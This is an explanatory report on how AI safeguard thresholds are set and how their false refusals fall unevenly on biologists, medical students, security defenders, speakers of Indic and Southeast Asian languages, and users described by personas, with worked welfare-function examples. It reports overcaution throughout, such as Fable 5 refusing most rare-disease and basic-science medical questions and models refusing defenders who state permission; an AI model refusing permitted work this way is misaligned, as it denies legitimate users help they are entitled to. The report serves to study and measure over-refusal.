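# Aggregating helpfulness across user groups when choosing a safety operating point

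## What is a safety operating point, and why does it matter how users are added up?

A safety operating point is the setting at which an AI system's safeguards run. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, and often add a filter. Making either safeguard stricter stops more misuse but also turns away more people who have a good reason to ask. This affects some users more than others. A filter against biological weapons may interfere with a biologist's work every day and hardly ever affect someone planning a holiday. Whoever picks the setting therefore trades losses to some people against gains to others, and needs a rule for combining the two. Economists and philosophers have argued at length for several such rules, which can lead to different settings from the same data.

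### How a score becomes a refusal

A safety classifier is a smaller model that reads each request, and often the reply too, and scores how closely the text resembles material the company wants to keep out. The company sets a threshold, usually written τ (tau), and the system blocks whatever scores τ or higher and answers the rest. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) names Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard as examples of these classifiers. Refusals that a model learns in training have no visible threshold, but developers can still make them more or less frequent through the training examples or the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

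Wherever the threshold sits, some harmful requests will score below it and get an answer. That is missed harm. Some legitimate requests will score above it, and blocking, declining or downgrading one of those is a false refusal, also called over-refusal. The usual measure of false refusal is the false-positive rate, which *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) defines as a count over a labelled test set:

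$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of harmless requests with score} \ge \tau}{\text{number of harmless requests}}$$

The same paper describes public code that got this count wrong. The code interpolated between neighbouring thresholds instead of counting, so it reported a false-positive rate of 50% for a detector that flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%. A small rate can also affect many people. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) points out that at a fixed rate of false blocking, more harmless traffic brings more false blocks. At 1%, a million harmless requests yield 10,000 false blocks.

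*Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which tests a detector for models that take both images and text, sets its threshold τ at 0.4 to keep false refusals low. It notes that an operator can change τ later without retraining the model or the detector. Raising τ lets through more harmless requests but also more harmful ones. This trade-off exists because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap; if they didn't, a threshold between them would make no errors. In the paper's tests, most of the difficulty came from one class of unsafe request that looked much like the harmless ones, while the other classes stayed fairly easy to separate over a range of thresholds.

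Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the same mechanism in a commercial product. When the biology classifier for the model Claude Fable 5 fires, the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5. This fallback is milder than a refusal, but the user still gets less than they asked for. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests showed that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. It knew that this would frustrate legitimate biologists. Some of the blocked content was a deliberate safety margin, meaning content that is very likely benign but close to the dangerous kind. The margin was so wide that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

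In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted. For a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin, this time because the model was better at cyberattacks, and accepted that some benign uses would suffer. So a company sets its operating point deliberately and revisits it with each new model.

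### The frontier between safety and helpfulness

Each threshold setting gives legitimate users a certain amount of help and carries a certain amount of expected harm. Plotting the two against each other across the threshold's whole range traces a curve. At the strict end, the system refuses everything. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) observe in *XSTest* that such a system would be perfectly harmless and completely useless. The safety-helpfulness frontier consists of the settings where any increase in helpfulness brings more expected harm. A setting off the frontier is wasteful because another one offers more help for the same expected harm.

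Drawing the curve requires measuring both errors, but until 2023 most safety tests measured only missed harm. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones ("How do I kill a Python process?") and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals of safe prompts to 14%, while full refusals of unsafe prompts fell only from 99.5% to 97.5%. A model from the French company Mistral rarely refused safe prompts, but it fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Adding a protective system prompt raised its full refusals of unsafe prompts to 87.5% and of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%.

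XSTest was small, and newer models soon answered nearly all of its prompts. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts, about 1,000 of them especially hard, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer anything. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Similarly, successive releases of GPT-3.5-turbo went from refusing 57% of the hard harmless prompts to refusing 13%, and the last release refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

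Two years later Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relation at all. Over 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the correlation between false refusals and harmful answers was −0.032. Their results on OR-Bench's own prompts include some lopsided pairs:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that drew harmful content |
|---|---|---|
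| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen beats Llama on both counts, and Airavata manages to be bad at both.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Cui and colleagues count a model as safe when it refuses a toxic prompt, so both of their axes measure willingness to refuse, and a model that refuses a lot will score high on each. Al Hasan and Biswas count a careful, harmless reply to a toxic prompt as safe too. Their measure of harm is also noisy. Two AI judges nearly always agreed about refusals but agreed only weakly about which answers were harmful, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. More importantly, both studies compare different models, and a better-built model can be ahead on both counts. Neither study traces the frontier of a single system as its setting changes.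 The frontier in Al Hasan and Biswas is one between models, made up of those that no other model in the study beats on both false refusals and harmful answers.

Evidence about a single system is closer to what an operator faces, and it shows the trade-off clearly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying the internal signals that lead a model to refuse makes it refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often, with the widest gap between the two refusal rates at moderate amplification. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares many ways of training the same kind of agent, a model that acts through software tools. Safer agents tended to be less helpful, and the results fell along one downward line (R² = 0.77, meaning that the line accounts for about three quarters of the variation). Training for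 both goals at once only produced another point on that line.

Better engineering can move the whole frontier. Anthropic probably did this when it retrained its biology classifier, since the company says the new version still generally catches the harmful requests. On the day of release, though, a company must choose an operating point for the classifier it has.

### One setting, several groups of users

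The same threshold can flag different shares of harmless requests in different populations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of several monitors to flag exactly 1% of a large pool of harmless chatbot requests. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second harmless pool, which came from a different chat service and went through the same filters. Wording alone can also change the result, as in the cases Anonto and colleagues collected, where a model accepts one phrasing of a harmless request and rejects a close paraphrase.

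Here, a user group is a set of people whose legitimate requests are similar in ways that affect how the safeguards respond, such as topic, language or profession. Real groups overlap, and a biologist may also write in a second language. The section "Which users lose the most when a model is made more cautious?" covers how to measure the inequality in refusals between groups. An overall average can hide this inequality. When Fable 5 launched, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. They also blocked almost every biology query, but the average was still low because most people do not ask about biology.

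Helpfulness here means the share of a group's legitimate requests that get a useful answer, from 0 to 1. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure. It lists the information the user legitimately needs for each request, about 18 pieces on average, and scores the fraction that a reply supplies. For suspicious-looking requests with innocent purposes, 14 models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of that information at the first attempt. When the user stated the innocent purpose at the outset, the range rose to between 25.1% and 72.1%, and a yes-or-no count of refusals would miss most of that difference.

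With a helpfulness figure for each group, the chooser still has to rank whole settings. A social welfare function does this: it is a formula that turns the levels of all persons or groups into one number. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938, to force economists to write down the value judgments in their recommendations. For groups numbered 1 to n, with helpfulness levels h₁ to hₙ, it has the general form

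$$W = W(h_1, h_2, \dots, h_n),$$

and the setting with the highest W wins. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, work mostly with a weighted average, in which a planner chooses how much each person's benefit counts. They add that equal weights are a choice like any other.

Four rules for building W dominate the debate:

- The utilitarian sum picks the setting with the largest total helpfulness or, what comes to the same thing for a fixed population, the largest population-weighted average.
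- The prioritarian rule adds up benefits after giving more weight to those that reach people at lower levels.
- The inequality-discounting rule ranks each setting by its equally distributed equivalent, the level which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution.
- Maximin picks the setting whose worst-off group is best off.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up, and later sections use them again. An AI system has three groups of users: general users, people writing in a second language, and biologists. Its operator can choose among four settings with the same expected harm from misuse, so expected harm gives no reason to prefer one. Each cell shows how helpful the system is to a group at a given setting.

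| Setting | General users (80%) | Second-language users (15%) | Biologists (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under A, a biologist gets a useful answer to one legitimate request in five, while general users barely notice the safeguards. Every row can have the same level of harm because a real system has more than one filter to adjust. The operator might filter biology very strictly and everything else lightly, which would give something like A, or relax the biology filter and offset the added risk by tightening others. Fable 5's launch was much like A, in that Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology so that it could offer the model to users in other fields.

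Moving from A to B gives biologists 0.40 and takes 0.04 from each of the other groups. Moving from B to C gives biologists another 0.15 but takes 0.08 from general users and 0.06 from second-language users. Whether either move is worth making depends on how the biologists' gains are weighed against the losses of the more numerous other users. The best setting therefore depends on which of the four rules is used.

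### When the choice of rule makes a difference

Every group in the table does better under C than under D, so ranking C above D requires no theory of fairness. It requires only the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which holds that an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Choosing D because it treats all three groups exactly alike would leave every group worse off than under C. The principle can't rank A, B and C against each other, because each is better than the other two for at least one group.

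The Pareto principle also settles a case that people often have in mind when they talk about making a model "more" or "less" cautious. Suppose the system has a single dial, the threshold τ, and the classifier's scores stay fixed. Raising τ lets through every request that passed before, plus some others. If an answer to a legitimate request is always a benefit, no user loses. If every group gains something, then the total, the weighted total and the level of the worst-off group all rise, and every rule that respects the Pareto principle ranks the looser setting as more helpful. If the company has also fixed a ceiling on expected harm, all of these rules, including utilitarianism and maximin, select the loosest setting under that ceiling.

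(Maximin needs a small repair here. If loosening helps only the better-off groups, the minimum stays where it was and plain maximin calls the two settings equal. Leximin, which breaks such ties by looking at the next worst-off group, gets the Pareto verdict right.)

The argument fails once settings shift the burden from one group to another, as A, B and C do. Using separate thresholds for separate topics can cause such a shift. Retraining can too, because a new classifier gives every request a new score, and some that used to pass may now fail even if the overall rate of false refusals drops. *The Entanglement Wall* shows the risk of judging such changes by a general test. Its detectors had a low rate of false blocking on one benchmark, but this did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, such as a biologist's questions.

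Rules can also disagree when only one safety control is being adjusted, if the operator weighs extra harm against added help instead of capping harm. The operator then loosens the control only while each further step adds enough help to justify the added harm, and the rules value that help differently. Suppose a step does almost nothing for general users but helps biologists a lot. In the utilitarian sum, the biologists' gain is weighted by their 5% share of the population and may be too small to justify the harm. Under maximin, the gain counts in full as long as biologists are the worst-served group, so the operator would loosen the control further. The section "How should the people whom safety measures protect be counted?" covers how heavily to weigh harm and who bears it.

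It is also doubtful that an answer always benefits the person who asked. A student writing about overdoses is better off with a system that answers in detail. A person in a mental-health crisis who types the same words may be much worse off, and no threshold on the text of that one message can tell the two apart. If a group has enough members whom such answers harm, loosening even a single threshold shared by all groups makes that group worse off overall and the others better off.

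## Which users lose the most when a model is made more cautious?

The largest recorded losses are among people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous, such as biologists, medical students and computer-security staff. Speakers of some languages also lose a lot, at least with one recent filter. The evidence that models refuse people because of who they seem to be is weaker, because nearly all of it comes from tests with invented users.

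Few studies tighten the safeguards of one system and record the effect on each group of users. Most compare how existing systems handle different kinds of request. The launch of Claude Fable 5 provides the closest thing to a before-and-after test, because researchers gave the same medical questions to Fable 5 and to two earlier Claude models that almost never refused them.

### People whose work sounds dangerous

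Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, ran eight sets of medical test questions through Fable 5, its predecessors Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5. They scored every answer against a fixed key and counted refusals separately from mistakes. On the four text-only sets, the other three models refused between 0% and 0.4% of the questions. Fable 5 refused far more:

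| Test set | What it asks for | Fable 5's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosis of a rare disease from a list of symptoms | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) |
| PathVQA | Reading of tissue images | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |
| PubMedQA | Conclusions of research papers | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) |
| MedQA | Answers to US medical licensing questions | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | Answers to specialist exam questions | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) |
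| MedXpertQA, images | The same, with clinical images | 32 of 400 (8.0%) |

On the two remaining sets, both about radiology images, Fable 5 refused nothing.

The difficulty of the questions does not explain these numbers. Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered, making it at least as accurate as the other models. Counting refusals, it missed 258 questions, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly.

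Even within medicine, refusals were unevenly distributed. Step 1, the part of the licensing exam that covers basic science, accounted for 92.3% of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused but only 45.1% of those it answered. By those shares, it refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the clinical ones. A student revising pharmacology would therefore be refused about ten times as often as a doctor asking about treatment.

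The rare-disease cases are harder to explain. A plainer prompt that didn't mention clinical decision support got answers to only 104 of the 1,115 refused cases. With that prompt, Fable 5 still refused 99.7% of the cases from a collection full of inborn metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria, but only 48.8% from a collection where the cases it answered were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. (The paper assigns these two rates to the original prompt, but the counts are consistent only with the plainer one.) Of three Marfan syndrome cases in a single collection, Fable 5 answered two and refused one.

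These rates are compatible with Anthropic's launch average of under 5% of sessions. Such an average is

$$\bar r=\sum_g p_g\, r_g,$$

where $p_g$ is group g's share of all sessions and $r_g$ is the rate at which its sessions trigger the safeguards. No single term can exceed the total, so $r_g$ can be anything up to $\bar r/p_g$. With an average of 4%, a group that accounts for 4% of the sessions could trigger the safeguards every time, provided nobody else ever did. The units differ as well, since Anthropic counted sessions and Okonkwo and colleagues counted single questions.

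Setting A in the invented example shows the same effect. If all users send the same number of requests, 8.7% of legitimate requests fail under A. Biologists make up 5% of the users, but their requests account for 46% of the failures.

The test by Okonkwo and colleagues provides limited evidence about Fable 5's users today. The researchers sent each question once, through the API, the interface other software uses to call the model. Anthropic's launch documentation described a fallback to Opus 4.8, but all 1,945 refusals came back labelled as Fable 5, and the researchers saw no sign that another model had responded. A working fallback would have reduced the harm considerably, because Opus 4.8 by itself scored 95.0% on MedQA and put the right diagnosis first in 27.4% of the rare-disease cases, about as often as GPT-5. The test also predates the August 2026 update to the biology classifier.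 The researchers could not tell from outside whether that classifier caused the refusals, since routine exam questions look nothing like the pathogen design that Anthropic said it was meant to catch.

Other companies' products refuse biologists too. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues had 14 specialists write 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model open files and run tools, but did not include Fable 5. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% and were highest for Anthropic's Opus models. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, not the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%.

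The 74% does not measure how often a typical biologist's requests would fail, because many of the routine tasks contain words like "pathogen" that tend to set off filters. The benchmark's makers also say that a developer might reasonably want to refuse some of these tasks. More direct evidence about the effects of caution comes from another 46 tasks the specialists wrote, which conceal a real hazard, such as a request to produce a protein whose attached sequence file turns out to encode a toxin. Combinations that refused more of these hazardous tasks also refused more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The higher refusal rate for routine tasks is less damning than it sounds, because the specialists hid the hazards in data files and kept obvious warning words out of the prompts.

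Computer security has the same problem because defenders and attackers share a vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 requests from a national competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Real requests from people doing a job are rare in this literature. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

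Refusal rates by task were 43.8% for hardening a system against attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious software, and zero for reading logs. These rates are probably too high, because Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching the replies for set phrases such as "potentially malicious", which a good answer about malware could easily contain. When three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the automatic count found them in 50%. The error may well be largest for the tasks with the highest rates.

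Users who said they had permission were refused more often. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Other differences between the requests could have caused that gap, so the researchers removed the permission statements and tried again. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models have learned to distrust such statements because attackers often make them falsely. Honest users who explain that they have permission therefore do worse than those who simply ask.

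### People who write in other languages

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a pair of open-weight filters that read a user's request before the main model does. The larger, called 4B because it has about four billion adjustable parameters, wrongly flags roughly 4% of harmless prompts on seven standard benchmarks. (The report gives both 3.5% and 4.7%.) Those benchmarks are mainly in English. The results by language group look very different:

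| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged, 4B filter | Harmless prompts flagged, 0.8B filter |
|---|---|---|
| European and Semitic | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| English | 16.1% | 22.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 17.6% | 22.5% |
| Arabic-script | 17.8% | 22.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 52.6% | 62.7% |
| Indic | 60.7% | 68.5% |

The filter flagged 16.1% of harmless English prompts on this harder test, so the 61% rate for Indic languages is a little under four times the English rate, not the fifteen times suggested by comparing it with the 4% from the easier test. The group names are also broader than the data. The averages are consistent with a test set of 17 languages in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one, so the table probably has no data on Tamil or Vietnamese.

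A gap of nearly four to one is still very large, and its origin is unclear. An early version of the filter was trained on translations of harmful prompts only, so it learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers then translated harmless prompts too, which helped, but the filter still did much worse on Hindi and Thai. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to thin training data, because harmful examples make up a smaller share of the Indic and Southeast Asian material (28.7% and 30.1%) than of the English (45.4%). Its own figures count against this explanation, since the share is even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for the European and Semitic group (26.7%), and the filter handles both groups about as well as English.

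A looser threshold for Hindi and Thai would block fewer harmless prompts but also let through more harmful ones, and the 4B filter already misses 9.3% of harmful prompts in Hindi and 12.0% in Thai, compared with 0.3% in English. When a filter is worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in one language, speakers of that language face a worse tradeoff between safety and helpfulness wherever the operator sets the threshold.

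These results come from a test of the filter alone. The report has no data from a product that uses it, and how much a user would lose depends on whether the operator blocks, reviews or merely logs flagged prompts. The test also concerns people who write in Hindi or Thai, not the second-language users in the invented example. A Hindi speaker who writes in English sends the filter an English prompt, perhaps with some unusual grammar.

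### Who the user appears to be

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) examined imperfect English, among other user traits, in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. They put a short autobiography of the supposed user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country.

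Claude left 3.61% of the questions unanswered when it was given no autobiography of the user, and 10.9% when the autobiography described a foreigner with little schooling. Neither trait alone had this effect. The rate was 3.77% for highly educated foreigners and 3.01% for Americans with little schooling. For foreigners with little schooling, GPT-4 and Llama 3 left 0.03% and 1.83% of the questions unanswered, slightly less than they did with no autobiography. One question that Claude declined to answer for these users was which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on.

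In a related experiment on the science questions, Claude answered 95.6% correctly when given no user autobiography, 91.7% when the autobiography described an American with little schooling, and 69.3% when it described an Iranian with little schooling. The drop reflects wrong answers as well as refusals.

It is less certain that real users are treated this way. In one typical profile, Alexei introduces himself in broken English as a man from a small Russian village who fishes and mends old cars. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that such profiles are caricatures and may exaggerate the effect. Claude also seems at times to have treated the autobiography as a part to play. Some of its replies begin with a stage direction about speaking in simple, broken English, and one claims to know nothing about investment because nobody in "my village" worries about such things. Playing an ignorant character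 is bad for the user, but it is a different fault from judging that the user should not have the answer.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, when the three models were about two to three years old. The set-up has become less artificial in one respect, because chatbots with a memory feature store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. A model may now receive something like an autobiography without the user typing one.

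*Dialect vs Demographics*, by Haq and Saldías (2026), separates what users say about themselves from how they write. The researchers asked two open-weight models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others the user claimed no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. One model, Alibaba's Qwen 3, never refused, so all the results on refusal come from Google's Gemma 3 12B.

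Users who said they were Black were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be refused than users who said they were White. Saying they were Singaporean lowered the chance of a refusal by 1.8 points. Refusals nearly disappeared when the instruction was in dialect, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

Their raw counts suggest a simpler explanation for the African American English result. Nearly all the refusals (98%) were soft ones, such as asking for the full prompt instead of completing the sentence. The model gave 630 of these when the user claimed to be Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 when it was in standard English with no claim about identity. Most of the drop from 630 to 116 therefore came from leaving out the self-description, and the dialect did not lower the count further. Only Singlish, with 16, had fewer soft refusals than standard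 English. The White and Singaporean self-descriptions together produced 848, so almost any self-description seems to have increased soft refusals, and a Black one increased them most.

A user who is asked for the full prompt has to send one more message, which is a much smaller loss than an outright block. In *Refusal as Silence* (2026), Luo, Kim and colleagues tested a different kind of harmless task, classifying pictures as male or female. They found that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, refused more often when the prompt gave a transgender or non-binary persona than when it gave a male or female one.

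These experiments show that some models change their behaviour when a prompt describes the user. They do not show how often real Iranians, Black Americans or transgender people get refusals from the products they use. Measuring that would require records of actual conversations and reliable information about who the users were. The studies of biology and security work are more reliable in this respect, because the subject of a request is in its text and researchers do not have to invent a user.

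### Refusals about a group

Some similar-looking research measures whether models refuse to speak for a group, rather than whether they refuse users who belong to it. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas on 16 open-weight models and three tasks: judging whether a text is offensive, judging how polite it is, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their prompts take the form "Would a Black person classify this text as offensive?", which a user of any race could ask.

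Refusals were most common for the Black persona (14.67% on average), followed by the White persona (12.34%), and least common for the able-bodied persona (4.24%). But the choice of model mattered more than the persona. Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the offensiveness questions, and it would have refused about 75% with no persona. The later Llama 3 8B refused 23.45%, and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10%. The refusal rate of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 17.27% in version 1.5 to zero in version 2.5.

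Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable. The evidence better supports the claim that they matter less in newer models, because Llama 3.2 3B is much smaller than Llama 2 13B. Google's models showed the opposite trend, with refusals of the offensiveness questions rising from 0.19% in the first Gemma 7B to 13.18% in the later Gemma 2 9B. Such refusals can decrease from one release to the next, but users cannot count on it.

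The distinction matters even more when the request is harmful. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) asked models to write demeaning texts about 41 groups, varying only the group's name. The models refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender than when it was French, Taoist or male. A high refusal rate in this experiment benefits Mexicans because the model produces less abuse about them. These rates show whom the safeguards protect, and counting them as false refusals would record that benefit as a loss.

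### What a lost answer costs

The studies above count refusals, and some also count wrong answers, but none measures how much an answer would have been worth to the person who did not get it. In the figures for Fable 5, for example, refusing a practice question for an exam counts the same as refusing a question about the possible diagnosis of a sick infant.

How much a user loses from a refusal depends partly on what else they can do. If Fable 5 refuses a doctor's question, the doctor can ask GPT-5, which named the right disease first in 27.7% of the rare-disease cases. The doctor's loss is then the difference between the two models' answers, plus the time spent switching. The loss would be larger for someone whose employer allows only one product, or who doesn't know that another company's model might answer. Some users could also reword their requests. Removing the claim of permission got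 some of the refused security requests answered, but a user would have to guess that the claim was the problem.

Refusals can also cost more than their number suggests. Wintermute and colleagues point out that when a model works through a long task, a refusal at any step can sink all of it. If each step has a probability q of triggering a refusal, independently of the others, the chance of completing k steps is

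$$(1-q)^k.$$

At a refusal rate of 5% per step, a 20-step task has only a 36% chance of reaching the end. Under the same filter, a biologist who hands over whole analyses would therefore report much larger losses than one who asks single questions.

Usage statistics also omit people once they give up on a product. If biologists leave after a week of refusals, the average number of refusals per session falls, even though nobody is better served. A survey of former users could detect this, but no study here includes one.

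The cyber-defence competition was an unusual chance to measure how much refusals hurt users, because every team received a score. Campbell and colleagues write in their methods section that they computed the correlation between each team's refusal rate and its score, but their paper does not give the result.

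## What value judgments does a single benchmark score contain?

A benchmark score is usually a weighted average over test questions. For m questions it has the form

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\,y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the model's result on question i and $v_i$ is that question's weight. In a plain average every weight is 1/m. Somebody still has to decide which questions go in, what $y_i$ should be when the model refuses, and how results on dangerous requests combine with results on legitimate ones. Those decisions settle how much each group of users counts, and they matter outside research. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, warn that claims based on benchmarks increasingly influence regulation, investment and the use of models in critical systems.

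### Which questions go in

In a plain average, a group's weight is its share of the questions. Suppose a test for the invented example has 80 questions from general users, 15 from second-language users and 5 from biologists. Setting A then scores 0.913, B 0.895 and C 0.830. B would overtake A if biologists supplied more than one question in eleven, however the rest were divided between the other two groups.

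In medical tests of Claude Fable 5, the overall refusal rate depended heavily on one test set. Across the six sets where the model refused anything, it refused 30% of 6,416 questions. Without the rare-disease set, the figure is 16%. Both figures are correct, but neither estimates how often the model would refuse a doctor, because the size of each set depends on how many cases somebody had collected.

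A benchmark that leaves out a group of users gives that group a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the firm's Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking of models, as mainly a test in English, and the firm measures performance in other languages separately. A model could therefore refuse most harmless requests in Hindi without lowering its score on the index.

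### Counting people or counting groups

Many evaluators average within each group first and then across groups, which seems fair and takes no account of group size. In the invented example it changes the winner:

| Setting | Every user counts equally | Every group counts equally | Same, with general users split into two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.913** | 0.687 | 0.755 |
| B | 0.895 | 0.793 | **0.825** |
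| C | 0.830 | **0.797** | 0.808 |
| D | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

C now leads narrowly, although the formula doesn't penalise inequality. The change comes entirely from weighting the groups equally, which makes one biologist count as much as 16 general users. Biologists get this extra weight because they are few, and the smallest group would have got just as much if it had been the best served.

Another weakness of averaging over groups is that the result depends on how the groups are defined, and there is rarely one obvious way to define them. The last column shows what happens if the operator splits general users into students and office workers, who get exactly the same service. B now wins, even though no user's experience has changed.

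The Intelligence Index also gives equal weight, 25% each, to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, regardless of how many people use models for each purpose. Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of models, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. A scientist who judged the model by its total would be misled, because the total is twice its science score.

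There are also weightings between counting people and counting groups. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, built a score that slides from one to the other. For each language l they take the number of speakers $n_l$ and the quality of the technology $u_l$, scaled so that 1 is the best possible. The weight of a language and the global score are

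$$d_l=\frac{n_l^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k} n_k^{\alpha}},\qquad S_\alpha=\sum_l d_l\,u_l .$$

This report writes the exponent as α because the original symbol, τ, already stands for a classifier threshold. Every speaker counts equally at α = 1, while every language counts equally at α = 0, so a language with a few hundred speakers counts as much as Mandarin.

The exponent α determines which languages' improvement would raise the score most. Values near 1 favour populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, intermediate values favour large but poorly served ones such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and values near 0 favour small, often endangered ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri. Blasi and colleagues also lower a technology's score for languages that have no test. The standard question-answering benchmarks covered at most 17 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages, so question answering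 scored very low near α = 0. An ordinary average over the tested languages would have hidden this lack of coverage.

For the three user groups, the formula ranks A first when α is above about 0.74, B first when α is between about 0.03 and 0.74, and C first only when α is below that range. C's lead under equal group weights is therefore fragile, while B leads over most of the range. Like the other averages here, this one assumes that a gain of 0.1 is worth as much to a biologist as to a general user, an assumption examined in "Can one group's helpfulness be compared with another's?"

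### What a refusal scores

An evaluator can count a refused question as a failure, leave it out, or score a fallback model's answer instead. Leaving refusals out makes a cautious model look better. On the medical licensing exam, it raises Fable 5's score from 79.7% to 96.6%.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers dealt with this when Fable 5 launched. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, ran its tests with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused. Scored that way, Fable 5 came second on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When refusals counted as failures, it came 94th. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the same kind of comparison for the later version:

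| Model and test | Fallback answers counted | Fallbacks scored as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |

The Vals Index, the company's overall score, hardly changes in either case, presumably because its tasks seldom trigger the filters. Anyone who looked only at the index would conclude that how refusals are scored matters little.

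The two GPQA figures describe different customers, so choosing one as the headline score means choosing which customers it represents. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged questions went to Opus 4.8 automatically, so 93.18% is closer to what those users got. Developers who used the API got a refusal on flagged questions unless they had enabled the fallback, so 55.56% is the better figure for developers who hadn't enabled it.

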